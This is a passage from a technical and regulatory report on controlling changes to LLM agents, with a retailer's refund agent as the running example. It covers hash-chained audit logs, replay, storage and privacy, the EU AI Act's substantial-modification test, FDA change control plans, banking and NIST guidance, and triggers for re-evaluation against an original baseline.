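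A document can influence a decision through something the agent said earlier in the conversation. Suppose the search had found the gifts page at turn three, the agent had told the customer "you have 60 days", and the refund had followed at turn four. Removing the page from turn four would change nothing, because the promise would still be in the conversation. Staff would have to rerun the conversation from turn three, and the customer's next recorded message might not fit the agent's new reply.

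The 250 test runs in the table cost about $2, at five cents for a conversation of six calls. Once staff know that the page was at fault, they can search the audit trail for its digest and find every other late refund that followed it. Those refunds may be worth far more than the original $180.

### Hash-chained logs

An audit trail is useful as evidence only if people can trust that nobody has altered it. A hash-chained log makes alterations visible by including the hash of each record in the next one. If $r_i$ is record number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

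$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, r_i)$$

The first record has no earlier hash to include, so it uses a fixed starting value. If an employee changes "$180" to "$80" in record 5,012, the record no longer produces the hash stored with it. If the employee updates that hash too, it no longer matches the one used to compute the hash of record 5,013. Software checks a log by recalculating every hash from the beginning. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the position of the first mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls, also distinguishes a missing record from an altered one.

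Logging adds little overhead. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a system in which each entry took 512 bytes and added about 48 microseconds. At 120,000 entries a day, the refund agent would need about six seconds a day for logging.

The chain does not protect against somebody who can rewrite the whole log. That person could change record 5,012 and recalculate every later hash, which an ordinary laptop can do for a month of records within minutes. The chain also does not reveal that somebody has deleted the last ten records, because the shorter chain is still valid. The retailer therefore has to keep copies of the latest hash where the log's administrators cannot change them. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that locks each file once written, or a public log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) publishes hashes on a blockchain. If the retailer sends a hash to its outside auditor every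 hour, an insider could secretly rewrite at most the last hour of records.

No chain can show that a record was true or complete when the harness wrote it. If a bug stops the harness from logging some calls, the remaining records still form an unbroken chain. The retailer can find such gaps by comparing the log with an independent source, such as the payment system, where every refund should have a matching record in the log.

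### Auditing a change and reproducing behaviour

Akhtyamov separates two things that an audit trail might provide. One is a reliable account of what somebody changed, why, how the change performed in tests and who deployed it. The other is the ability to make the system behave the same way again. Akhtyamov confused the two in an earlier version of the work, until a referee objected.

Akhtyamov's simulations produced 540 hash-chained logs with 43,814 records, and every log passed verification. Each gate decision was recorded with the digests of the harness before and after the proposed change, so the logs can be used to identify which harness was in use. Because the simulated agent was an ordinary program with a fixed sequence of random errors, the same harness also produced the same behaviour.

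With a hosted language model, the same harness can behave differently if the supplier changes the model, the sampling settings change, a tool returns different data or the document index is updated. In the coffee machine example, the audit trail can prove which prompt was in force and who approved it, but the agent might not make the payment again if the run were repeated.

To replay the refund on a hosted model, the retailer needs:

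- the same dated version of the model, for as long as the supplier offers it
- the same sampling settings
- the exact context, including today's date or any other value that the harness inserted
- the recorded passages, since a new search might find different ones
- the recorded tool replies, since the order system now shows the coffee machine as already refunded
- regular results from a fixed set of prompts, to show whether the model has changed under the same name.

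Akhtyamov lists most of these. Even with all of them, a replay produces a range of responses rather than a copy of the original, so staff need 50 runs. In some runs the agent may call a tool it did not call in April, and the record will have no reply for that call. Staff can supply a reply from a simulated order system or count those runs separately. The retailer also cannot record hidden instructions that the supplier adds.

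Vendors use "replay" loosely, so a buyer should check whether a product can rerun the model or only play back the stored steps. Playback shows what happened but cannot test what caused it. Quessada-Vial found that all five platforms in the comparison record an agent's steps, but only LangSmith fully supports replay. The other four support it in part.

Replay becomes impossible when the supplier retires the model. Staff could run the same context on its successor, but that would test the successor, not the retired model. The retailer should therefore investigate serious disputes before the retirement date.

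### Storage

If the average context is 32 kilobytes, or about 5,000 words, saving all of it for each of the 120,000 daily calls takes

$$120{,}000 \times 32 \text{ KB} = 3.84 \text{ GB a day}$$

which comes to about 700 gigabytes over six months. Most of this is repetition. The 32 kilobytes might divide up as follows:

| Part | Size in an average call | What the retailer has to store |
|---|---|---|
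| System prompt and tool descriptions | 16 KB | One copy of each version |
| Four retrieved passages | 8 KB | One copy of each page version |
| Memory | 1 KB | One copy of each entry |
| Conversation and tool replies | 7 KB | About 2 KB of new text per turn |

If the harness stores each part once and refers to it by digest, the new text takes 240 megabytes a day. A 512-byte record for each call adds about 61 megabytes a day. The other parts change too rarely to add much, so the total over six months is about 55 gigabytes.

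Staff then have to rebuild a context from its parts, and they could miss a mistake. If old code inserts an extra line that no reference covers, as happened with Grok, the rebuilt context will lack that line. Staff can detect this by comparing the digest of the rebuilt text with the recorded digest of the full text. If the two differ, the rebuilt text is not what the model received.

Agents that run for hours need more space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that a million runs a day, each with a thousand recorded steps, would produce half a terabyte of records daily, excluding the content. For the refund agent, storing even the full 700 gigabytes would cost $14 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Privacy is a better reason than cost to store each part only once. In a six-turn conversation, the customer's first message appears in six contexts, so if each context were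 stored in full, the retailer would have to find all six copies to delete it.

### Privacy and deletion

The audit trail holds customers' names, orders and complaints, and anyone who can search it can read them. The retailer should give access only to the people who investigate disputes, and it should log their searches. It should also remove unnecessary details, such as card numbers, before they reach the model. If the harness hides them only in the log, the saved context will differ from what the model received, and a replay will not be exact.

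A hash-chained log makes it harder to delete a customer's data, because removing a record breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* solves this by keeping the content separate from the chain. Each record's hash covers the decision and a digest of the content, while the content is stored in an encrypted field. When the retention period ends, software clears that field, marks the record and adds a new entry about the deletion. The chain still passes verification because its hashes don't cover the cleared field.

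But the digest remains, and anyone can test guesses about short content against it, as with the memory entries. Here the retailer can't delete the digest without breaking the chain, but it can make guessing useless by adding a long random number to each piece of content before hashing it, storing the number with the content, and deleting both together, including any copies in backups.

The remaining data may still identify somebody. A record that customer 70412 received $180 on 15 April is personal data as long as the retailer can look up the number. The retailer could use a separate code for each customer in the log and delete the link between code and customer on request. A lawyer would need to judge whether that satisfies the law in a particular case.

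Deleting the customer's messages also makes a replay impossible. Staff can still prove that the agent paid and which configuration it used, but they can no longer test why it paid. The retailer could keep full contexts for six months, which would cover most disputes, and keep the short records for longer. It may have good reason to keep a disputed conversation until the dispute is settled.

### Logging duties and standards

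The refund agent probably has no logging duty under the EU AI Act. Nannini and colleagues say that the Act's transparency rules and EU data protection law apply to customer service agents that process refunds. They class such an agent as high-risk only if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions, which might happen if the retailer also used it to decide who may buy on credit.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the article does not require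 hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises a similar six-month duty for deployers, the organisations that use such systems. A retailer with no such duty could still adopt six months as a sensible default.

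Two standards will add detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging for AI systems worldwide, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and relates it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. A provider that followed the finished European standard would be legally presumed to have met the requirements it covers.

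A contents page for the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), lists events that should trigger a log entry, including ordinary user requests, suspected attacks, model drift and inputs outside the system's domain. For the refund agent, the first message in Welsh would be an input outside its domain. The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on events that may indicate a substantial modification and on regularly reconsidering which events to log.

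An operator could probably follow these standards and still be unable to explain the coffee machine refund. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists the information the ISO/IEC draft requires, including error messages, recovery steps, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The summary does not mention the full text of a model's input, which is needed to replay a decision. The draft also sets no fixed format, so two operators' logs may be hard to compare.

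OpenTelemetry, an existing open standard for following a request through a system, represents the request as a trace made up of spans. Each span records one step, such as a search or a tool call, with its start, end and details. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests writing audit records as spans, so that an operator doesn't have to build a second system for them.

But ordinary tracing is meant for tasks such as finding slow searches, so many teams save money by keeping only a sample of traces. If the retailer keeps 10%, there is a 90% chance that it has no trace of the disputed refund. *Agent Flight Recorder* points out that monitoring platforms are built on the assumption that the operator is honest, and their logs are not designed as evidence for outsiders. It describes an early proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, for an agent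 audit format with hash chains and optional digital signatures. The retailer could use OpenTelemetry for the structure, switch off sampling for any conversation that involves a refund, and add its own hash chain.

### How the three methods compare

Unlike versioning and audit trails, regression testing can reveal a bad change before it reaches customers, though staff must know about the change to test it. Versioning lets staff restore an earlier version if the fault is in a component they control. An audit trail helps with all five failures in the table, but only after they happen. None of the three can stop a hostile message when it arrives, so the retailer still needs firm limits on what the agent can do.

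| Failure | Versioning | Regression testing | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad prompt edit | Identifies the edit and restores the old prompt | Can catch it before release, if the cases cover the affected behaviour | Finds every conversation that used the new prompt |
| A silent model update | Cannot detect it, because the supplier keeps the weights | Can detect it afterwards, if staff regularly repeat fixed requests | Helps to date the change, but exact replay may no longer be possible |
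| A misleading document | Restores the previous page | Misses a page published after the tests, unless the edit triggers new ones | Finds the decisions that followed the page, and supplies the context for a removal test |
| A corrupted memory | Shows when the entry appeared and allows staff to remove it | Usually misses it, because test accounts hold different memories | Traces the entry to its source and to later conversations that used it |
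| A hostile user turn | Has nothing to restore | Covers only the kinds of attack that staff thought to include | Preserves the message and the agent's actions, which staff can turn into a new test case |

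## Which changes official rules treat as needing reassessment

So far the retailer has set its own rules for changing the refund agent. If it used the agent to decide who may buy on credit, or if a hospital used a similar agent to advise patients, the law might also require a new assessment after some changes. Official rules differ on what counts as a change, and several of the newest documents are non-binding drafts or recommendations.

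### The EU's test for a substantial modification

Before a high-risk AI system goes on the EU market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the AI Act's requirements for risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

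1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into use.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not require reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

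Article 3(23) covers a change that affects compliance, while the recital covers one that "may affect" it. Almost any prompt edit may affect accuracy, so the recital's wording would cover far more edits. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so the article's narrower test should prevail. A provider that relies on the narrower test still needs evidence, most obviously from regression tests, that the edit left compliance intact.

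For most standalone high-risk systems, including those that judge creditworthiness, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The provider therefore decides both whether a change is substantial and whether the changed system passes, although the authorities can later disagree. A company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. A retailer could become the provider of a lending agent it had bought by rewriting the agent's prompt.

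None of this applies to high-risk systems yet, because the July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start from 2 August 2026 to the 2027 and 2028 dates given earlier. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly, which is a separate test with its own uncertainties.

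### Four changes to a lending agent

Suppose the retailer also lets the refund agent decide which customers may pay for a purchase over 12 months. The agent is now high-risk because it judges creditworthiness. The retailer completes a conformity assessment and documents the agent's prompt, tools, lending policy and memory rules, along with the kinds of change it expects to make. The table shows how the test might then apply.

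| Event | Probably not a substantial modification | Probably a substantial modification |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | A clearer explanation of repayment dates | An instruction to mark down applicants who have recently changed jobs |
| New tool | A tool that emails the customer a copy of the agreement | A tool that buys applicants' spending histories from a data broker |
| Retrieval within a session | The agent finds a lending page that the assessment covered | An author adds a page that sets income limits outside the assessed range |
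| Accumulating memory | The agent saves a preferred repayment day from a fixed list | The agent saves free-text notes on which customers tend to miss payments |

The wording about repayment dates might not require reassessment even if the retailer had not planned it, because an unforeseen change meets the third condition only if it affects compliance or the agent's purpose. The instruction about job changes would alter who gets credit and might disadvantage younger applicants, so the retailer's evidence on accuracy and bias would no longer apply to the agent. If the retailer had documented such an instruction and tested it in the original assessment, it could add the instruction later without a new assessment.

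A new tool can affect whether an agent complies with the rules even if the agent rarely uses it. If a retailer gives its agent access to spending histories, the agent receives a new kind of personal data, possibly with errors that the retailer has never measured. A tool for emailing agreements mainly needs a check that it sends them to the right people.

Retrieval is the easiest of the four to classify, because the retailer's assessment already covered the agent searching for pages and using them. But if a page contains new income limits, an author has changed the lending rules through the document index, even though the search works as before. If the retailer recorded only that "the agent retrieves policy pages", it would have a weak argument that it had foreseen this change.

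The exception for systems that continue to learn may cover an agent's memory, since notes about customers can change how the agent carries out its task while its weights stay fixed. But the exception covers only changes that the provider determined in advance. A list of 28 possible repayment days easily meets that condition, but free-text notes don't, because nobody can determine in advance what an agent will write in them.

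### Whether drift can be a modification

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift cannot be traced cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. On this view, the provider of such an agent cannot show that it complies at all, which is a more basic problem than whether to repeat its assessment.

Drift fits the test badly. Suppose the lending agent writes 2,000 memory entries a day, and over a year its approval rate for applicants over 60 falls from 70% to 62%, although their finances have not changed. That is an average fall of about 0.00001 percentage points for each of the 730,000 entries. Staff could not measure any single entry's effect on compliance, yet by the end of the year the agent may be discriminating by age.

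The text of Article 3(23) better supports a reading in which stored memory is part of the AI system and its accumulated effect can be a substantial modification. On this reading, the lending agent was substantially modified during the year, though nobody could say on which day. If a "change to an AI system" meant only something that somebody does to it, the agent would have had no substantial modification all year, because nobody edited it. But then there would be little point in exempting predetermined learning, since learning could never be a modification.

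Under either reading, the retailer would have to find and fix the fall in approvals. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life, and other articles require the provider to monitor the system and correct it if it stops complying. The second reading would also require a new conformity assessment.

The conclusion about barring systems from the market depends heavily on the word "untraceable". If the retailer logs every memory entry and regularly reruns a fixed set of credit applications against saved copies of the memory, it can detect the fall and find the notes that caused it. The argument is persuasive against an agent whose memory nobody can reconstruct, but much weaker against one that keeps its memory in a few fields and records every write.

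The Act also covers part of this problem. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed into later operations. For example, an agent might use its own past refusals as evidence about new applicants.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, read the test as a rule about identity that determines when a changed system is no longer the one the provider assessed. They are concerned about the many changes that don't meet this test. A provider may recalibrate a system or update a software component without needing a new assessment, and people who rely on the system may then get a different answer to the same input without knowing why.

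Ferrario and Hatherley propose separate thresholds for telling different groups about such changes, because announcing every update would make the important ones easy to miss. Suppose a permitted prompt edit makes the lending agent refer 9% of applications to staff instead of 5%. The credit team needs to know, since its workload has nearly doubled and the referred cases are now probably easier on average, but an applicant may not. Ferrario and Hatherley use a medical example, and the thresholds remain a matter of judgement.

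The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying the test for substantial modification, which could settle some of these questions. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues reported that the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents or about behaviour that changes at run time, and that its help desk called its own thinking on agents "only preliminary".

### When a supplier has modified its model

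The lending agent is built on somebody else's model, and the EU regulates the system and the model separately. Companies that supply general-purpose models have their own duties. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version, and takes on those duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

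If training the original model took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the threshold is $10^{25}$. Fine-tuning the model with $10^{22}$ operations would use a thousandth of that. Editing the prompt, adding a tool or filling a memory involves no training, so these changes could not reach the threshold, however much they changed the model's behaviour. The threshold is a sensible way to keep small companies from taking on a large supplier's paperwork, but it does not show when a system needs testing again.

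The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, comes closer to such a guide. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". A company that signs the chapter writes a report on each such model explaining why its risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined. The code's examples of what could do so include further training after the main run, access to additional tools, more computing power at the time of use, and a material change in how other systems integrate the model. When a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change.

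Access to tools may therefore trigger reassessment even though the weights stay the same. The code does not list system prompt edits as a trigger. A supplier could reasonably treat a large edit as a change in the model's tendencies, but the code leaves that judgement to the supplier, at least at first.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numeric threshold for a substantial modification. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a report.

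A developer that sets its own threshold can set it high. Publishing the threshold offers some protection, because outsiders can compare it with other companies' thresholds and check whether the developer keeps to it. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires anything of the retailer, but a retailer can still learn from a supplier's published threshold that changes below it may arrive without a report.

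### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed scheme for approving changes in advance. Normally, the manufacturer of a cleared medical device must make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or before a major change in intended use. The manufacturer decides whether a change meets that test and records its reasons. The FDA aims to decide on a typical submission within 90 days of review time, so a manufacturer that edited a prompt every month and made a submission for each edit would have about three under review at once.

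A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to market a device. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan is available in all three of the FDA's main routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

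A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists. Suppose a manufacturer sells software that reads patients' messages and suggests how soon a nurse should call each of them:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as revisions to the instructions for recognising chest pain.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It might require 300 new test messages that describe emergencies, with none missed, which would show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 1% of such messages.
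- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. Instructions that are more alert to chest pain may catch more heart attacks but also send more healthy people to hospital, so the protocol would need a limit on false alarms too.

The plan does not cover a revision that misses two of the 300 emergencies, or a change nobody listed, such as letting the software book ambulances. In either case, the manufacturer has to abandon the change or return to the ordinary rules.

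This closely resembles the pre-approved kinds of change in the retailer's scheme. The main difference is that an outside body has checked the limits and tests in advance, so the manufacturer cannot quietly relax them to meet a deadline.

Most AI devices the FDA has authorised have no such plan. Many predate the scheme, and a plan is useful only to a manufacturer that can predict its changes in some detail. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, and "improve the prompt as needed" would not qualify. The manufacturer also has to do the work of writing the plan before it has earned anything from the device, and it may never make the changes the plan describes.

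### What the FDA is asking about generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. It contains 26 questions, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

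Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, has argued since 2024 for several of the ideas in the FDA's paper, so its enthusiasm is to be expected.

Question 22 concerns which changes a manufacturer may handle inside its own quality management system, without going to the FDA. The retailer faces a similar problem in deciding which edits need individual approval. Any answer will have to cover prompts, because a manufacturer can rewrite a device's instructions in an afternoon, and the effect may be as large as if it had changed the code.

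Question 24 concerns updates by the supplier of the underlying model. Change control for devices generally assumes that the manufacturer starts each change, but here the supplier may. The paper suggests that the manufacturer could repeat the device's original benchmarks after an update and compare the results, perhaps under a predetermined plan. Innolitics had earlier proposed rerunning a test every night to detect unannounced model changes, and it advises manufacturers to negotiate fixed versions and advance notice. A nightly test finds a change only after patients have begun using the new model, so it cannot replace a fixed version.

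The manufacturer also knows little about a model it rents. The paper therefore raises the possibility of a confidential file in which a supplier would tell the FDA about its model's design, training data and known failures in healthcare, and commit to giving notice of updates. Manufacturers could refer to the file in their own applications. But filing would be voluntary, and according to the paper, suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose".

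The paper also proposes that manufacturers test the finished device as patients will use it, rather than the model alone, which brings the prompt, tools and other parts of the harness into the evaluation. They would also test it on realistic conversations of several turns. A patient might begin by asking what a blood thinner does, which calls only for information, and end by asking whether to skip tonight's dose, which calls for a decision. The device's task has then become riskier, although nobody has changed the device. The FDA would include such conversations in the original tests, so manufacturers would have to foresee this kind of shift, and it would not count as a new version of the device.

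The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring might consist of repeated benchmarks, checks by clinicians on a sample of real conversations, and tests for drift. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that a pre-release study measures one version of a model months before anybody uses it.

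Lenz (2026), who advises device companies at a law firm, is more cautious in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Lenz points out that the current quality rules require new checks after release when the design changes. A generative device may change continuously, or perform worse without any distinct modification, and then nothing triggers the checks. Lenz thinks predetermined plans could help, but the quality rules may also need updating. The FDA has previously offered to rely on monitoring after release, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so.

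Lenz also objects that the paper discusses how to test a device before it explains how to specify what the device should do. This is a serious gap for change control. If the manufacturer of the triage software has never specified how the software should respond to a patient with mild chest pain and a history of panic attacks, repeating the benchmarks after an update may show that its answers have changed, but not whether they are now wrong.

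### Guidance for banks

American banks have followed official guidance on model risk since 2011. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance covers statistical models and ordinary AI models, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

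The exclusion leaves banks without specific guidance on the systems whose changes are hardest to control. For a conventional credit model, the guidance links the timing of validation to how often and how much the model changes, and recommends extra analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose. It offers no equivalent advice to a bank whose lending agent gets a new prompt every week. The same footnote says the bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

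The exclusion makes less legal difference than it may appear to, because SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against a violation of law or an unsafe practice that results from poor model management. A bank would be unwise to assume that this power does not extend to agents.

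In April the agencies also promised to ask for public comment on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said in a bulletin (OCC 2026) that the request would come "in the near future". The request does not appear to have been published by early December.

The OCC has since filled part of the gap on its own. On 4 November, its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for OCC examiners. The title uses the administration's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems than to the models SR 26-2 covers.

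The framework ties the strength of controls to what could go wrong. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need stricter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that after a "material change" a bank may reassess the use and record again what the system may do, which data and tools it may use, and when a person must step in. A bank may also revisit its privacy analysis when the model, its supplier, the data or the purpose changes.

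Under this approach, a bank that gave its customer service agent a refund tool would have good reason to reassess the agent, even if the prompt and model stayed the same. It is harder to judge whether a prompt edit that seems minor to its author calls for reassessment. The word "may" is also deliberate because, as Morrison Foerster points out, the framework sets no requirements for banks. The framework indicates what examiners are likely to ask about.

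### NIST's control overlays

An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to a particular technology by selecting controls and explaining how they apply. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including generative assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The overlays were still in development in early 2026.

A finished overlay could help the retailer if it specified whether prompts, tool descriptions and agent memory are controlled items. NIST's older guidance exempts database content from change control, and an agent's memory is technically database content. The underlying catalogue is mandatory for federal agencies but generally optional for private companies. Because the overlays deal with security, they would also be of limited help with a prompt edit that makes an agent approve too many refunds but creates no weakness for an attacker.

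### Who decides, and what can be approved in advance

| Rules | What triggers a review | Who decides | Can changes be approved in advance? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unforeseen change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The provider, subject to challenge by the authorities | Yes, if the original assessment covered them | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
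| EU code for general-purpose models | A change that materially undermines the case for the model's safety | The supplier, overseen by the AI Office | No specific procedure | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer, by its own published criteria | No approval needed, only a public report | Binding |
| FDA rules for devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of use | The manufacturer at first, then the FDA | Yes, through a predetermined plan | Binding, though the guidance on plans is not |
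| Bank examiners' framework | A material change | The bank, with questions from examiners | Left to the bank | No requirements |
| NIST's catalogue and planned overlays | A type of change on the organisation's own list | The organisation | Yes, by the organisation itself | Mandatory for federal agencies; overlays in development |

None of these rules would make a customer's message a change that needs review. They apply to systems, models and uses, and the original assessment should already have covered messages. This supports the retailer's decision to handle messages as ordinary inputs, but it also makes the description of the operating envelope very important. A provider that wrote "text messages in English about purchases of up to $2,000" can tell when the lending agent has left the range it assessed, whereas "customer enquiries" is too vague for that.

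The company making a change is nearly always the first to decide whether it matters. There is no practical alternative when a company edits its prompts weekly, but the company has an interest in finding that an edit is minor. Predetermined changes reduce this conflict of interest because the company must commit to limits and tests before it knows which edit it will want to make. Under the AI Act, however, most providers of standalone systems judge those limits themselves, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan.

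The rules fit together least well when a supplier updates a hosted model. Suppose that after an update to the model behind the lending agent, the agent begins to refuse more applicants. The supplier may have updated its risk report under the EU code and published another in California, correctly concluding in both that the new model is no more likely to cause a catastrophe, but neither report would cover the refusals. The retailer, as provider of the lending agent, would have to check whether its system still complied. If it had not foreseen the update, it might need a new conformity assessment, even though it did not make the change and could not delay it. The retailer can avoid most of this by using a fixed version of the model and describing in its original documentation how it will test the next one.

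## Setting the triggers for re-evaluation

The retailer can now version, test, release and trace a change to the refund agent, but staff still have to decide how much testing each change needs. A full evaluation before every edit would take too long, and a single evaluation at launch would soon be out of date. The retailer needs a written rule listing which events trigger re-evaluation and what work each one requires.

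### Four triggers and three responses

The rule can start from the reasons for approving the agent. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, when the company accepts the risks of one of its most capable models, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. If the retailer approved its agent partly because staff must approve any refund of $200 or more, raising that limit would remove one of the reasons for the approval.

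Four kinds of event can undermine an approval:

| Trigger | Setting for the refund agent | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| A change to a named component | A new version of anything in the manifest, or an edit to a help page | Faults that staff can find before release |
| A measured shift in behaviour | A drift alarm, or one serious incident such as a leaked address | Changes that nobody announced |
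| An accumulation of small changes | 500 edits since the last full test, or a total fall of 3 points from the original baseline | Losses too small to notice one at a time |
| Elapsed time | Six months since the last safety evaluation | New attacks and new uses |

Elapsed time is a reason to re-evaluate an agent even if the agent stays the same. OpenAI treats a single test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to prompt and equip models. Attacks on a refund agent improve in the same way. An agent that resisted every known persuasive text in June may give in to a new one in November.

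The retailer can respond to a trigger with one of three levels of testing:

- Targeted tests cover the cases that the change is most likely to affect, such as 50 questions about kettles after an edit to the kettle page.
- The full regression suite runs every case on the new version, the current version and the original baseline.
- A new safety or compliance evaluation repeats the affected parts of the original approval, such as attack tests, privacy checks and any legal assessment. Somebody who did not make the change decides whether the agent passes.

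Staff can choose between them by considering four features of the change:

| | Targeted tests | Full regression suite | New safety or compliance evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One customer or topic | Most conversations | A new group of users, or a new path between customers |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo the effects | Some payments or promises would stand | The harm could be permanent, as with leaked data |
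| Permissions | The same or fewer | The same, but the agent may use them differently | New tools, data or spending authority |
| Operating envelope | Well inside | Near the edge, or in an untested combination | Outside |

The most demanding answer in any row determines the response. For example, a tool that looks up customers' bank details needs a new safety evaluation even if the agent uses it in only one conversation in a thousand. Staff can estimate the reach of a change from the dependency graph.

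### Why the original baseline matters

Suppose the original prompt passes 90% of cases and the refunds manager edits it 20 times. Each edit lowers the true pass rate by half a point, and the retailer rejects any edit that lowers it by more than 3 points.

| Edits so far | True pass rate | Fall from the previous version | Fall from the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
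| 6 | 87.0% | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 7 | 86.5% | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 80.0% | 0.5 points | 10.0 points |

If staff compare each version only with the one before it, all 20 edits are within the limit, yet the agent ends up mishandling 2,000 more conversations a day than it did at approval. Comparing each version with the original as well would show that the cumulative change exceeds the limit at the seventh edit.

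Better tests of individual edits would not solve this, because detecting a half-point fall takes about 45,000 runs of each prompt. Comparing the current prompt with the original, using 1,396 runs of each, has an 80% chance of showing a significant fall after the sixth edit and a 95% chance after the eighth.

Repeated comparisons produce false alarms, as daily drift tests do. Staff can repeat any failed comparison on fresh cases before acting on it. Across 20 harmless edits, this lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 64% to about 5%.

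The retailer should not replace the original baseline after every successful test, because the agent could then lose almost 3 points each time and never fail. Setting a new baseline should require repeating the whole approval, in which somebody responsible for refunds explicitly accepts any loss. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly compares a new version of a model with the last version that was fully assessed for dangerous capabilities, which may be older than the last release. Google DeepMind is looking for gains in capability rather than losses in quality, but both can add up over a series of small changes.

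An old baseline becomes harder to use over time. If the retailer extends its returns period, the original prompt will give outdated answers, so staff should compare the versions only on cases whose correct answers have not changed. If the supplier retires the original model, staff can regrade its saved answers with the current grader.

### Reviewing before pausing

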